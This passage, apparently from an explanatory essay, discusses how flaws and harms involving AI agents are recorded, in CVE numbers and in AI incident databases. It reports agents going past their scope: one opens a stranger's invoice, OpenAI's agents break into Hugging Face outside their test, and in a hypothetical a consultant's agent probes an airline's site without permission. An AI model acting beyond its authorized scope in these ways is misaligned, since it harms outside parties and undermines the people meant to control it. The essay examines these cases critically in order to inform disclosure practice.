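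This is sensible advice, though a security vendor has an interest in giving companies a new kind of problem to track. The evidence is one anonymized case, and the paper does not claim to show how common such setups are. Calling the setup a vulnerability stretches the word, as the paper partly concedes by saying it is not a new class of risk. A public number would add little, since no other company has exactly the same combination of agents, passwords and settings.

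The agent's behavior can still belong in another public record, such as an AI incident database. Longpre and colleagues define an AI incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and their reporting form can send one report to several developers and incident databases. If an agent opened a stranger's invoice, an incident report suits the case better than a CVE record does, because other users of the same agent may want to know what it did.

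The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would need more than one kind of record. The previously unknown flaws in Artifactory qualify for CVE numbers because JFrog's other customers run the same program. A mistake in how Hugging Face set up its own servers usually would not qualify. CVE numbers also would not cover the agents' decision to attack a company outside their test, which is what most people would want to know about.

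### What a number proves

A CVE number identifies a flaw. It does not give anyone permission to test for the flaw on someone else's computer or show that the finder acted properly. The CVE program does not require finders to follow a particular disclosure policy, and a CNA needs evidence that the flaw exists but does not need proof that the finder had authorization.

Suppose the consultant's agent probes the airline's website without permission and finds a flaw in booking software that many airlines use. The software's maker confirms the flaw, gets it a CVE number and credits the consultant. A researcher who found the same flaw in her own copy of the software could have received an identical record. The airline can still sue the consultant, and an advisory that describes where she tested would help its case. An owner choosing a testing firm, or an AI developer deciding whose safeguards to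 loosen, should therefore ask how the firm gets permission and keeps its agents within scope, as well as how many CVEs it has.
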